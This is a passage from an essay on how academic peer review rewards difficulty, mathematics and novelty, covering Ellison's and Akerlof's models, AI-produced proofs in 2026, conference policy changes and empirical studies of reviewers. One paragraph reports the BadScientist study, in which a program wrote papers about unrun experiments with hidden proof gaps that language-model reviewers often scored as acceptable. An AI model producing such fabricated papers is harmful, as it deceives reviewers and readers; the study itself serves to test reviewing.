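In one of Ellison's examples, the journal accepts 30% of papers and gives equal weight to the quality of the idea ($q$) and the polish added in revision ($r$). Authors put about 83% of their time into ideas, and $q$ ranges from 0 to 0.83. Authors whose $q$ is below 0.48 give up, because no revision could get the paper accepted. Between 0.48 and 0.68, they revise as much as they can and sometimes succeed. Above 0.68, they do the minimum the referees require and are always accepted. The papers that narrowly fail therefore have weaker ideas than the accepted ones but are, on average, better polished.

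This version of the model does not determine $\alpha$. Authors work on whatever everyone thinks matters most, and the journal fills up whether that is ideas or polish. So Ellison asked how referees learn what the standard is. They see what revisions other referees demand on the papers they submit, and whether the editor accepts the papers they have refereed.

Suppose referees become slightly too strict. The editor still has the same number of slots, and so accepts some papers that the referees expected to fail. These papers tend to have modest ideas but to have been revised as much as their authors could manage. Their acceptance suggests that the standard for publication is low, but the referees have also received tough reports on their own work. They can better explain both by deciding that the standard is a little lower than they thought and that $r$ counts for more. They then demand more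 $r$ from the next authors, who spend more of their time on it.

One episode of strictness would shift standards only slightly before they settled. To get a long trend, Ellison assumed that authors slightly overrate their own first drafts. An author who does this thinks the required revisions lifted the paper to a higher standard than it actually reached, and holds others to that imaginary standard. Referees are then always a little too strict, the editor keeps surprising them, and $\alpha$ keeps falling. When authors overrate their drafts by 0.01, $\alpha$ takes about 200 rounds to fall from 0.8 to 0.4. The decline stops before ideas become worthless, at the point where no idea is good enough to guarantee that its author can eventually get the paper accepted.

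Referees who pad their lists of demands to impress an editor or hold back a rival would cause the same drift, even if they weren't overconfident. *Economics peer review* (Siemroth, 2024) proposes a rule that would limit such padding. Referees would have to separate essential requests from optional ones, and could make no more than three essential requests.

Ellison admitted that the theory is delicate, because the drift depends on many values of $\alpha$ being almost equally stable, and small changes to the model would remove that feature. Papers might also have grown longer because more economists were competing for the same space, or because they had used up the best ideas. Even if $\alpha$ did fall, readers may have been better off, since $r$ includes clear writing and careful checking. Ellison's model leaves out what readers want, so it can't show whether the change did harm. He also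 saw some reason for hope, because if many standards are possible, researchers may be able to move to a better one just by discussing what they want and agreeing on it.

### Hardness bias in economics

The economist George Akerlof was much surer that the standard had become harmful. In *Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics* (2020), he argued that his field rewards "hard" research and penalizes "soft" research. By "hard" he meant precise, so a routine statistical analysis counts as hard, while even a year of exhausting interviews with bankers counts as soft.

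Like Ellison, Akerlof used two dimensions, but he applied them to the choice of topic. Topics differ in importance and in hardness, meaning how precisely economists can study them. Suppose one topic scores 9 for importance and 2 for hardness, while another scores 4 and 8. A researcher who counts importance double picks the more important topic, by 20 points to 16. If journals and promotion committees weigh the two equally, the harder topic wins by 12 points to 11. The resulting "sins of omission" are papers that nobody writes, so they are difficult to find by reading journals.

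Akerlof gave three reasons for the bias. Economists take pride in being more rigorous than other social scientists. Referees and committees find it easier to judge whether work is precise than whether it is important, which is the noisy-judgement problem again. And people who like mathematics are more likely to become economists, and they then evaluate the next generation. This selection can reinforce itself, because biased rewards attract people who value hardness for its own sake, and those people make the rewards more biased.

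Akerlof thought that new ideas suffer most, because an established theory already has precise tools and a new one usually doesn't. Economists who want to challenge the established theory also have to use tools designed for it. He also blamed the bias for overspecialization and for tenure committees' heavy reliance on whether a candidate has published in five leading journals.

Akerlof's main example in his talk *Sins of Omission* (2017) was the 2008 financial crisis. He explained that macroeconomists had a core model of the whole economy and studied departures from it one at a time. They protected each departure with what the economist Ricardo Caballero called "assumptions designed to kill unwanted effects". But the crisis came from several departures interacting, so economists working this way could not have foreseen it. Statistics wouldn't have helped much either, because few financial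 firms are big enough to cause a crash, and managers who take dangerous risks hide them. Akerlof thought that economists needed a more forensic approach and had little incentive to take one. That seems plausible, though the example doesn't show that softer research would have predicted the crisis.

Akerlof described this as a multitasking problem that also draws researchers towards problems that are *easy* to pursue. So hardness bias and credit for technical difficulty can favour opposite kinds of work. A field with a strong hardness bias might publish thousands of undemanding applications of standard tools that a field rewarding difficulty would reject. Evidence that economists undervalue interviews is therefore weak evidence that theoretical computer scientists overvalue long proofs.

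### Difficulty as evidence about the author

Everyone prefers an important paper to an unimportant one, other things being equal. Akerlof's account therefore leaves open why an editor would take a hard, unimportant article over an easy, important one.

One answer is that the editor is really judging the author. Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling explains how this could make sense. A signal is something that takes less effort for capable people than for others, so that only they find it worth sending. Suppose that a university post is worth twelve months of work to a young researcher, and that a certain kind of theorem takes a strong researcher six months to prove and a weaker one eighteen. Only strong researchers will then choose to prove such theorems, so the university can identify them even if nobody ever uses the theorems.

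An author who replaces twenty pages of advanced analysis with two pages of algebra does readers a great service, but an editor may likewise feel that such a short paper doesn't deserve a publication that could win its author tenure. Professors have plenty of practice at judging work this way, because they grade students' essays, which serve mainly as evidence about the student.

Editors also have their own reputations to protect. Every reader can see when a simple paper is empty, but if an empty paper is full of difficult mathematics, most readers will give up after two pages and assume that it was at least professional. An editor who isn't sure of their own judgement can therefore protect themselves by publishing difficult papers. This is bad for readers, who should want editors to take more risks, because they can easily ignore a worthless article but would gain a lot from a classic.

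These explanations lead to different predictions. If difficulty signals ability, it should matter most for young authors and much less for those whose ability everyone knows. If editors are protecting themselves, authors' ages shouldn't matter, but editors should become bolder when nobody can connect them with a decision. Anonymous submission makes it harder for reviewers to reward a particular person, though an employer can still read the acceptance as a sign of ability. Competition could strengthen any of these pressures, and it is central to the complexity theorist Oded Goldreich's account.

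### The case that difficulty is an honest filter

Defenders of difficulty as a standard would object that the first illustration treated importance and difficulty as unrelated, when researchers have probably already found most of the easy important results.

Suppose, then, that the correlation between importance and difficulty is 0.5, and keep the other numbers the same. Take a reviewer who cares only about importance and gives no credit for difficulty itself. The best estimate of a paper's importance is now

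$$0.21 \times \text{apparent importance} + 0.30 \times \text{apparent difficulty}$$

This reviewer is right to put more weight on difficulty than on their own impression of importance. Apparent importance alone accounts for 25% of the variation in true importance, and adding apparent difficulty raises that to 36%. A venue that told reviewers to ignore difficulty would therefore choose less important papers. Difficulty deserves the larger weight only if its correlation with importance is above about 0.39. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but any positive correlation justifies giving difficulty some weight.

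Reviewers may also reward difficulty out of a sense of fairness. Ellison imagined a referee who agrees that a paper with a good idea is better than others in the journal, but wants to reject it because its author skipped work that everyone else had to do.

A filter like this makes mistakes. One possible example comes from David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine learning company. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) calls the second-best theorem of his career "shockingly easy to prove". Once he had the right preliminaries, which were even easier, the proof took a few pages. A reviewer who judged it by difficulty would have underrated it. However, a defender of the filter can accept such exceptions, because one easy theorem doesn't refute a correlation between difficulty and importance.

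The multitasking problem is a more serious objection. Once authors know that reviewers treat difficulty as a sign of importance, they have a reason to add difficulty to unimportant papers, and doing so weakens the correlation between difficulty and importance. Difficulty remains a reliable sign only while it takes a lot of effort to produce.

### What happens when hard proofs become cheap?

Difficult proofs became much easier to produce in 2026. On October 6, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results produced by its AI, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, no fast algorithm can give even a slightly better approximation than the standard methods do. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that hardly anyone had yet understood any of the proofs. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz,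 who is married to Aaronson and had worked towards proving the conjecture for many years, found the paper impossible to read without help from an AI. Reviewers can no longer treat a dense, exhausting proof as a sign that its author worked hard, because it may have taken no human effort to find.

In November, Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The proof was 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the 1970s.

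On the same day, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Computer scientists already had a randomized method whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the network, and a non-random one that came extremely close. Finding a non-random method that matched the randomized one had been a major open problem for decades, and Moshkovitz had spent about two years on it. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Khanna and colleagues wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". Their own work was to check, simplify and clarify the proof. A year earlier, a hiring committee would reasonably have taken such a paper to show exceptional problem-solving ability.

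In the earlier example, a theorem took a strong researcher six months and a weaker one eighteen. If AI cuts both to one month, signalling theory suggests that everyone will produce one, because the post is still worth twelve months of work. The university will then be unable to tell the candidates apart, and should eventually stop giving credit for theorems of this kind. But as long as some committees still give credit, a researcher without a theorem looks weak, so nobody wants to be the first to stop producing them. Difficulty could therefore lose its value only after venues have filled with machine-made theorems.

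Venues appear to be filling. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the two leading conferences in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions each year in 2025 and 2026. For 2027, its organizers limited each author to five papers and expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without the new rules. The public list of STOC submissions has 1,665. Other conferences grew as well.

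| Conference | Change in submissions for 2027 |
|---|---|
| STOC (theory) | from about 800 to 1,665 |
| SODA (algorithms) | up 50% |
| ITCS (theory) | up 66% |
| ICLR (machine learning) | from 20,000 to 60,000 |

STOC's organizers expected AI to increase submissions, and the timing of the increase is consistent with that. But these figures don't distinguish people who send a false signal by submitting a machine's theorem they don't understand from experts who use AI to finish three good papers instead of one.

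Machine learning theorists have also been automating their papers. In *pAI/MSc*, released in March, Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio (2026) described a system of 23 specialized AI agents that turns a researcher's hypothesis into a draft with proofs, experiments and a literature review. They wanted it to need at most ten human interventions. They found that a single agent tended to settle on generic plans, so they made three agents argue about each project. One pushes for questions that practitioners care about, another for rigorous and novel mathematics, and a third for a good story. The developers thought that research produced by AI as of February still fell short of serious academic standards, but proofs released since then make that judgement seem outdated, at least for the mathematics.

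Abdelmoneum and colleagues' other difficulty may last longer. A computer can often check whether a step in a proof is correct, but they knew of no automatic score that reliably measures the worth of a piece of research, partly because its significance may take years to become clear. The human reviewer in the first illustration faced the same asymmetry. AI developers can train and test their systems on correctness, so correct proofs should keep getting easier to produce, while judgements of importance may not improve nearly as fast.

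If so, making proofs easier to produce won't automatically make reviewers better at rewarding importance. The reviewer who cares only about importance, and used difficulty as a clue to it, should ignore difficulty completely if AI reduces the correlation between the two from 0.5 to zero. That will end the bias towards difficulty, but the reviewer's choices will be worse, because they will again account for only 25% of the variation in importance instead of 36%.

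In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Princeton computer scientist Mark Braverman (2026) describes a similar loss. He writes that proving a difficult theorem used to establish its significance, though far from perfectly, and that AI has broken this link. Mathematicians could rely on a familiar scoreboard to settle questions of value, although someone still had to choose the goals. Now, he thinks, they have to argue openly about what matters. He rejects the charge that this is moving the goalposts to protect human pride, since nobody would blame appraisers for lowering the price of gold if someone discovered a cheap way to make it.

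### What venues now say about proofs

STOC's organizers worried that people could now solve an important open problem without understanding it or why anyone cares about it. So under new rules for 2027, authors must give their names, post their papers publicly, disclose substantial use of AI, and record a 20-to-30-minute video explaining the work. According to the call for papers, the committee will put substantial weight on clear exposition and may reject an opaque paper without a full review. Authors must explain the importance of their result and its main technical and conceptual ideas within the first twelve pages.

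None of these rules directs reviewers to give less credit for a difficult proof. They replace the signal that AI has weakened with a video explanation, which is easier to give for someone who understands the theorem. This should catch authors who can't answer basic questions about their own paper, but it won't show whether the theorem matters, because people can explain trivial results very well. AI can help with the script, so clear explanations may become easy to produce too.

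FOCS, the other leading theory conference, is considering a more direct change. In *FOCS community survey*, its organizers Rabani, Canetti and Servedio ask whether the 2027 conference should give more weight to conceptual contributions, such as new questions and definitions, and less to solving major open problems. They also ask whether papers that used AI should be held to a different standard, and whether incomprehensible writing is enough reason to reject an otherwise strong paper. The survey is open until January 4, 2027, and isn't binding.

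Mathematicians have gone further, though so far only in recommendations. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from an October meeting of 32 mathematicians at Harvard, says theorem production has been the main measure of achievement for decades. It recommends that mathematicians stop giving primary credit to whoever proves a result first, especially when AI can supply the proof with little work, and give more credit for new questions, clear exposition, and turning an AI's proof into something people can read. Brune and van Erven (2026), in *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands*, make a related point using the mathematician Terence Tao's contrast between an age of "proof scarcity" and one of "proof abundance". When proofs were scarce, solving problems could stand in for deeper goals such as insight.

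In *Evaluating mathematical merit* (2026), Qi Guo, a mathematician at Renmin University, proposes a stricter rule that subtracts everything standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand, and gives credit for what remains, such as choosing the problem or inventing a concept. The standard is still a kind of difficulty, but measured by what machines can do. But the tools improve so quickly that a proof that would earn credit when its author starts writing could earn none by the time a reviewer reads it.

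Guo's rule would also penalize honest authors if evaluators applied it only to disclosed AI use. Kretschmer (2026) argues in *On AI Disclosures* that journals and conferences should require detailed disclosure, but an author who expects to lose credit has a reason to disclose as little as possible. Guo's own standard is whether AI *could* have done the work. This removes the reward for hiding AI use, but reviewers then have to find out what the tools can do.

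Younger researchers need to know which of these standards will apply to them. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (2026), Harlev, a PhD student at Cornell, asks institutions to decide now what work they want to encourage and to start rewarding it in the current hiring cycle. In *Speeding Up the Process of Mourning* (2026), the computer scientist Omer Reingold thinks that slight adjustments to publication rules won't be enough, and that senior colleagues who hope otherwise are bargaining over a loss they haven't accepted.

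The spanning tree paper's ranking depends heavily on what reviewers choose to reward. A committee that rewards the solution of famous problems would rank it near the top. Under Guo's rule, Khanna and colleagues would lose credit for the main ideas, and perhaps for much of the checking and simplifying too. The Harvard group would count making the proof readable as an important contribution. The algorithm's practical gain is probably small, because the earlier method was already so close to the ideal, so its relevance lies mainly in answering a theoretical question. Reviewers have to judge how much that answer is worth, and difficulty used to make that judgement easier.

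## Do reviewers in fact favour mathematics, difficulty and novelty?

The evidence that reviewers like complicated mathematics is weak, although the belief is common enough to joke about. Weiherer and Egger's *From Zero to Hero* (2023) describes a spoof program that makes every equation in a paper harder to understand so that a leading conference will accept it. The best-known experiment tested whether an added equation raises people's opinion of research, but the participants weren't conference reviewers and the research wasn't machine learning. Studies of real machine learning reviews are far larger, but most either measure how often reviewers disagree or report correlations that could have several causes.

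### A meaningless equation

Kimmo Eriksson, a mathematician who had moved into social science, suspected that social scientists were too much in awe of mathematics. For *The nonsense math effect* (2012), Eriksson recruited 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each read two abstracts from well-cited papers, one about how foragers share food and one about how a criminal record affects job seekers, and rated the quality of the research in each from 0 to 100.

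Eriksson added a sentence to the end of one of the two abstracts, chosen at random. The sentence described a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and included an equation adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything that the equation's symbols could stand for. Eriksson subtracted each person's rating of the unaltered abstract from their rating of the altered one. The confidence intervals in the table below are calculated from the averages and standard deviations that Eriksson published.

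| Field of degree | People | Average advantage of the equation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |
| Everyone | 200 | 4.7 | 1.8 to 7.6 |

The equation impressed people from the humanities, social science and education, but not people from mathematics, science and technology. Mother Jones' *How Technical Sounding Nonsense Can Boost Your Career Prospects* (2012) and Good Authority's *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2013) both added medicine to the fields it impressed. With only 16 people and an average of 3 points, the result for medicine could easily be chance. Experience didn't seem to reduce the effect, which was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research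 reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

The participants earned 50 cents for about five minutes' work, 88% had a master's degree but no doctorate, and they saw only abstracts. No replication with professional reviewers appears to have been published, so the finding rests on one sample and one equation.

Machine learning reviewers mostly resemble the group that the equation did not impress. The interval for that group rules out an advantage of more than about 3 points, which is some evidence against the idea that technical people give credit for any equation. But that group could easily dismiss Eriksson's equation because it had nothing to do with food or prisons. An unnecessary theorem in a machine learning paper is usually correct and on the paper's subject, and a reviewer may need an hour to notice that the paper's claims don't depend on it.

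The relevant expertise may also be narrower than a degree in science. Eriksson thought that people might be impressed by whatever they don't understand. A reviewer who trains image classifiers can recognise an irrelevant equation, but may not understand a proof about random processes. If Eriksson is right, the effect should reappear among machine learning reviewers when the mathematics is far enough from their own work. We can't test this with Eriksson's data, because the study included no mathematics that was hard for the scientists.

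### Biologists cite equation-heavy papers less

Readers, by contrast, appear to cite papers with more equations less often. Fawcett and Higginson (2012), in *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists*, counted the equations in all 649 papers that three leading journals of ecology and evolution published in 1998, and the citations those papers had received by 2011. They estimated that each additional equation per page in the main text was associated with 28% fewer citations. Citations from non-theoretical papers fell by 35%, while those from theoretical papers hardly changed. Equations in an appendix made no difference.

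The size of the effect is less certain than these percentages suggest. In Fawcett and Higginson's statistical model, the effect of equations varies with the paper's length, and the published coefficients appear to imply that the 28% figure applies to a paper of zero pages. For a nine-page paper, the same coefficients give a drop of roughly 15%.

Several scientists wrote to the journal to object. Gibbons (2012), in *Do not throw equations out with the theory bathwater*, reanalysed the data and let the effect differ between the three journals. This model fitted better, and in *The American Naturalist*, the most theoretical of the three, papers with more equations got more citations. Gibbons also pointed out that biologists may be less interested in theory than in data, and that citation counts can't separate this from a dislike of equations. Fernandes (2012), in *No evidence that equations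 cause impeded communication among biologists*, objected that the correlation doesn't show that equations reduce citations, since the same papers might have been even harder to follow without them.

Chitnis and Smith (2012), in *Mathematical illiteracy impedes progress in biology*, accepted the pattern but blamed the readers. They had once described a model of malaria immunity entirely through analogies, and found the description useless for further work because nobody could formalize it. They also warned that reviewers are less likely to check equations moved to an appendix. Fawcett and Higginson argued in the title of their reply to the letters that communicating theory takes "more explanation, not fewer equations".

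Even in physics, papers with more equations may attract fewer citations. In *Comment on ‘Are physicists afraid of mathematics?’*, Higginson and Fawcett (2016) analysed papers from two volumes of *Physical Review Letters* and found 6% fewer citations for each extra equation per page. Kollmer, Pöschel and Gallas (2016), who had collected the data, disagreed. In *Reply to comment on ‘Are physicists afraid of mathematics?’*, they maintained that citation counts are too noisy to support any clear trend.

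Even if the biological pattern is real, mathematics could still impress reviewers. A reader who gets stuck can close the paper and cite something else, but a reviewer has to give a verdict, and one who can't follow a proof will find the proof hard to criticize. Editors also tend to send theoretical papers to theorists, who are least put off by equations.

If referees favour equations, we should expect equation-heavy papers to be cited less. Suppose referees accept a plain paper only if its idea is excellent, but accept one full of equations if its idea is merely good. The published equation-heavy papers will then have weaker ideas on average, and readers will cite them less, even if no reader minds equations. Fawcett and Higginson studied only published papers, so their data fit this explanation as well as their own. Telling the two apart would require studying the rejected papers too.

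### What machine learning authors think will please

Authors write with reviewers in mind, so their papers give some evidence of what they think reviewers want. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of the 100 most-cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They labelled every sentence that presented a quality as desirable, more than 3,500 in all.

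Almost all of the papers (96%) appealed to performance, and 77% appealed to novelty. Four other values, namely efficiency, quantitative evidence, generalization and continuity with earlier research, each appeared in between 84% and 89% of papers. Neither mathematical depth nor difficulty is among these six most common values. Even if authors believe that theorems win over machine learning reviewers, the most successful ones spend more of their opening pages on results. This fits Szepesvári's remark that beating a benchmark was the surest route to publication.

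Birhane and colleagues also checked how each paper justified its choice of project. They found that 68% of the papers didn't mention a societal need, 17% mentioned one without explaining how the project related to it, 11% explained this somewhat, and 4% rigorously. This is evidence that authors feel little pressure to argue for practical relevance, but it doesn't show that the work was irrelevant to the technical problems it addressed.

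These papers were later cited heavily, and there were no rejected papers to compare them with. A larger study, *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025), covers more ordinary work. It ran word-based classifiers over 226,600 abstracts that 86 venues published between 2013 and 2022. Computer vision and similar fields again stressed performance, generalization and novelty. In theoretical computer science, authors mentioned simplicity less over the decade. The researchers suggested that theories may have become more complex, though authors could also have stopped advertising simplicity because they thought reviewers would mistake it for a lack of depth. The classifiers put "theoretical grounding" in the same category as understanding a phenomenon, so they can't distinguish a theorem from an explanation.

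### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS has twice measured how much a decision depends on who reviews the paper. In 2014, the program chairs sent a random tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. Each committee accepted about half of the papers the other accepted.

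In 2021 the conference, by then more than five times as large, repeated the experiment. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, found that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Committees that accepted the same share of papers by lottery would have disagreed on 35%. The two committees agreed least about the top papers, choosing 29 and 25 for special presentations with only 3 in common.

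The organizers asked the area chairs why their committees had disagreed. In 48% of the answers, the chairs said the paper was borderline. In other cases the committees valued the contribution differently, or one had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

Disagreement hasn't obviously grown since then. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used public ICLR scores to simulate a second committee for each paper. Huang estimated that 20% to 25% of decisions in the years 2017 to 2025 would have changed, and found no robust trend. The method is exploratory, and it somewhat understated the disagreement when compared with the 2021 experiment.

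None of this directly shows that reviewers favour mathematics. Neither experiment compared theoretical papers with other papers, and a preference shared by both committees would have made them agree more. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that both chose papers by counting references would be perfectly consistent but still wrong.

But the 2014 data are relevant to one proposed cause of such a preference, that reviewers can judge difficulty more reliably than importance. Reviewers gave each paper a quality score from 1 to 10 and an impact score, which was 2 if the work was different enough to have a major impact and 1 if it was incremental, "even though it may be technically correct and well executed". The two committees' average quality scores had a correlation of 0.55, where 1 would be perfect agreement, while their impact scores had a correlation of only 0.27.

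Much of the gap may come from the scales, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that importance is harder to judge. Averages of a few yes-or-no answers agree less closely than averages of marks out of ten, even when the underlying opinions are equally reliable. If three reviewers per committee had rated quality on a two-point scale, the correlation would have dropped from 0.55 to about 0.41 if half of the papers got the higher mark, or to about 0.36 if only a fifth did. (Both figures assume that reviewers' errors are independent and follow a bell curve.) The impact figure of 0.27 is lower still, but its standard error is 0.075, so chance could explain the remaining difference. Quality also isn't the same as difficulty, since reviewers were supposed to base it on clarity, originality and significance as well as soundness.

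Cortes and Lawrence also counted the papers' citations seven years later. Among accepted papers, the quality score had no significant correlation with citations (0.05), and the impact score had a weak one (0.16). The correlation with quality was low partly because the accepted papers all had fairly high quality scores. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation between quality score and citations was 0.22. So reviewers had some ability to spot weak papers but were much less able to rank good ones.

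Among accepted papers, the best predictor of citations was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence guessed that reviewers feel confident about clearly written papers, which readers then cite. The correlation could also come from the review form, on which reviewers who hadn't carefully checked the mathematics were supposed to rate their confidence 3 out of 5 or lower. Papers with a lot of mathematics may have had lower confidence scores, and if machine learning researchers respond to mathematics as the biologists in Fawcett and Higginson's study did, those papers would also have had fewer citations. Nobody has published the breakdown that would show whether this happened.

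### Equations, scores and acceptance

ICLR publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers, so researchers can compare reviews with acceptance decisions. Reviewers score each paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, and give an overall rating. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) reports that the overall rating correlates most strongly with contribution, then soundness. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) covers 150,634 reviews from 2024 to 2026. It found that the presentation score had about a third as much weight as the contribution score in predicting acceptance, with the other scores held fixed.

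ICLR reviewers appear to reward contribution most, but their contribution scores may include credit for difficulty. ICLR's form, like NeurIPS's, has no score for difficulty, so a reviewer who admires a long proof will probably reward it under contribution. The acceptance analysis also compares papers only within the same research area. This suits its purpose, but it means the analysis cannot detect any advantage that theory might have over other areas as a whole.

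*PaperScorer* (2026) takes a more direct approach, describing a system that predicts acceptance from features of a paper, including the amount of mathematical notation per 1,000 words. Notation has a small positive weight, +0.06 for ICLR papers and +0.19 for papers from arXiv, a public archive. The software counts pairs of dollar signs, which authors type around anything they want typeset as mathematics. It therefore counts a learning rate of 0.1 the same as a theorem if the author typed the number between dollar signs.

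Earlier evidence comes from research on natural language processing. *Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (2019) compared three-word phrases in accepted and rejected papers at a major conference in that field and concluded that accepted papers "tend to use more mathematics (of a particular kind)". The researchers based this on a few phrases that they picked by hand from the most distinctive ones. The mathematical example was "(z x)", which may be what remains of a formula for the probability of *z* given *x*. Models that use such formulas were fashionable at the time. Other distinctive phrases referred to appendices, significance tests and plans to release code.

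Both results fit the claim that reviewers like mathematics, but they also fit several other explanations. Authors with more training may write more equations and also have better ideas. Some topics need more notation, and those topics can be popular for unrelated reasons. A careful team that defines its terms precisely will use more symbols than a careless one. Even a strong correlation between equations and acceptance would not show whether an accepted paper would have been rejected without its equations.

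### Do reviewers reward novelty or punish it?

Novelty is easier to study than difficulty because researchers can calculate it, but the results seem to conflict. In *Is novel research worth doing?* (2022), the sociologist Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues examined more than 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals, including *Cell* and a group of physics journals. They counted a manuscript as novel if its reference list combined journals that authors rarely cite together. The most novel fifth of manuscripts had an acceptance rate 6.5 percentage points above that of the least novel fifth. Editors favoured novelty even when reviewers' recommendations were the same.

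In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues (2016) found that experts gave lower scores to highly novel research proposals and to proposals close to their own specialty. They ran a real competition for medical research grants and randomly assigned 142 experts to evaluate 15 proposals each, from a pool of 150. They measured a proposal's novelty by how many of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in the medical literature.

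The grant study has the stronger design, because random assignment prevented experts from choosing proposals they already liked. The proposals still differed in more than novelty, though, and the most original ones may have been weaker in other ways. The journal study has the further problem that authors decide what to submit. Someone with a strange idea may send it to *Cell* only after getting unusually convincing results.

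The two findings can both be true. A grant reviewer has to judge work that nobody has done yet, and has less evidence to go on when the proposal combines ideas in a new way, whereas a journal reviewer can see the results. Teplitskiy and colleagues also found a much larger advantage, 16.3 percentage points, for manuscripts whose references were mostly conventional. Journals apparently favour papers that add something new to familiar work.

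A new proof technique for a problem that everyone in the field already studies fits that description very well. In its guidelines for theory papers, NeurIPS asks reviewers to look for this kind of technical novelty. A new question with an easy answer is more like the grant proposal, since its value depends on what other people will do with it. This would give technical work an advantage over conceptual work even if reviewers didn't value difficulty itself. But this is an extrapolation, because both studies cover the natural sciences and medicine, and neither measured new mathematics.

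### Language models as reviewers

Some reviewers now get help from AI, which might also favour technical prose. *The AI Review Lottery* (2024) reports that a detection program flagged 4,887 of the 28,028 reviews for ICLR 2024 as AI-assisted, or about 17%. The same program flagged between 1% and 2% of reviews for the 2018 to 2022 conferences, written before ChatGPT existed, so false alarms can account for only a small part of the increase. The researchers concluded that AI-assisted reviews raised papers' scores and chances of acceptance. They didn't examine whether these reviews were more favourable to mathematics.

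*BadScientist* (2025) comes closer. It describes a program that wrote machine learning papers about experiments nobody had run, using several tricks to make them convincing, such as including a rigorous-looking proof with a hidden gap. Language models acting as reviewers often gave these papers scores high enough for acceptance, sometimes after flagging doubts about their integrity. Because the papers were entirely fabricated, the experiment can't show what a proof would add to an honest paper's score. The reviewers were also 2025 models. Current models are much better at checking proofs, though they may still give a paper credit for a theorem that is correct but irrelevant.

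Researchers could quickly find out whether language models favour unnecessary mathematics. They could add an unnecessary theorem to each of 1,000 papers and ask a model to review the original and the altered version in separate conversations. If models preferred the altered versions, that would be a reason to worry about AI-assisted reviewing, but it would be weak evidence about human reviewers.

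### The experiment that nobody has run

No published study appears to isolate the effect of adding a theorem to a machine learning paper. Eriksson randomized the mathematics but did not use machine learning reviewers or papers. The NeurIPS chairs used both, but their two committees saw the same text, so the mathematics did not vary.

An experiment could combine the two designs. Volunteers would supply unpublished papers whose main claims rest on experiments. For each paper, a theorist would write a correct theorem that is on the same subject but isn't needed for the claims, such as a guarantee for a convex special case, as in the original Adam paper. One version of the paper would include the theorem, and the other would include the same length of extra prose, perhaps a fuller description of the method, so that length alone couldn't explain a difference in scores. Independent experts would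 confirm beforehand that the evidence for the claims is equally strong in both versions. Each version would then go to two reviewers who don't know that the other exists.

The experiment wouldn't have to be large. Measure scores in units of their standard deviation, and suppose that half of the variance comes from the individual reviewer, which is roughly what Cortes and Lawrence found. Each version's average then has a variance of 0.25 from its two reviewers, and the difference between the versions has a variance of 0.5. The number of papers needed for an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.1 standard deviations, at the usual 5% significance level, is

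$$N \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.5}{0.1^2} \approx 392$$

This comes to about 1,600 reviews. ICLR (2026) collected 76,139 for its 2026 conference, so the experiment would add about 2% to the reviewing work, whereas the 2021 NeurIPS experiment added about 10%. Even an advantage of 0.1 standard deviations would raise a borderline paper's chance of acceptance from 50% to about 61% if a conference decides by the average of four scores.

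The separate scores would help explain any advantage. If the theorem raised the score for soundness, reviewers would be treating it as support for claims it doesn't support, which is what Lipton and Steinhardt feared. If it raised only the score for contribution, reviewers might reasonably think that a correct theorem is worth having, even in a paper that doesn't need it. If the advantage appeared only among reviewers who don't work on theory, Eriksson's effect would extend to people with scientific training.

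An experiment comparing a short proof with a laborious one, to test whether reviewers favour difficulty, would be harder to arrange. The organizers would need papers whose authors had found both proofs, and would have to keep reviewers from noticing that the laborious one was avoidable. But some authors already have both, because they wrote up the long proof before finding the short one.

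## Do hiring and promotion reward difficult mathematics?

Employers decide who can stay in research. They might reward mathematics directly, by preferring theorists, or indirectly, by counting papers in journals whose reviewers like theory. Most of the evidence on both comes from economics, because economists have long studied their own careers.

### What economics students thought would help them

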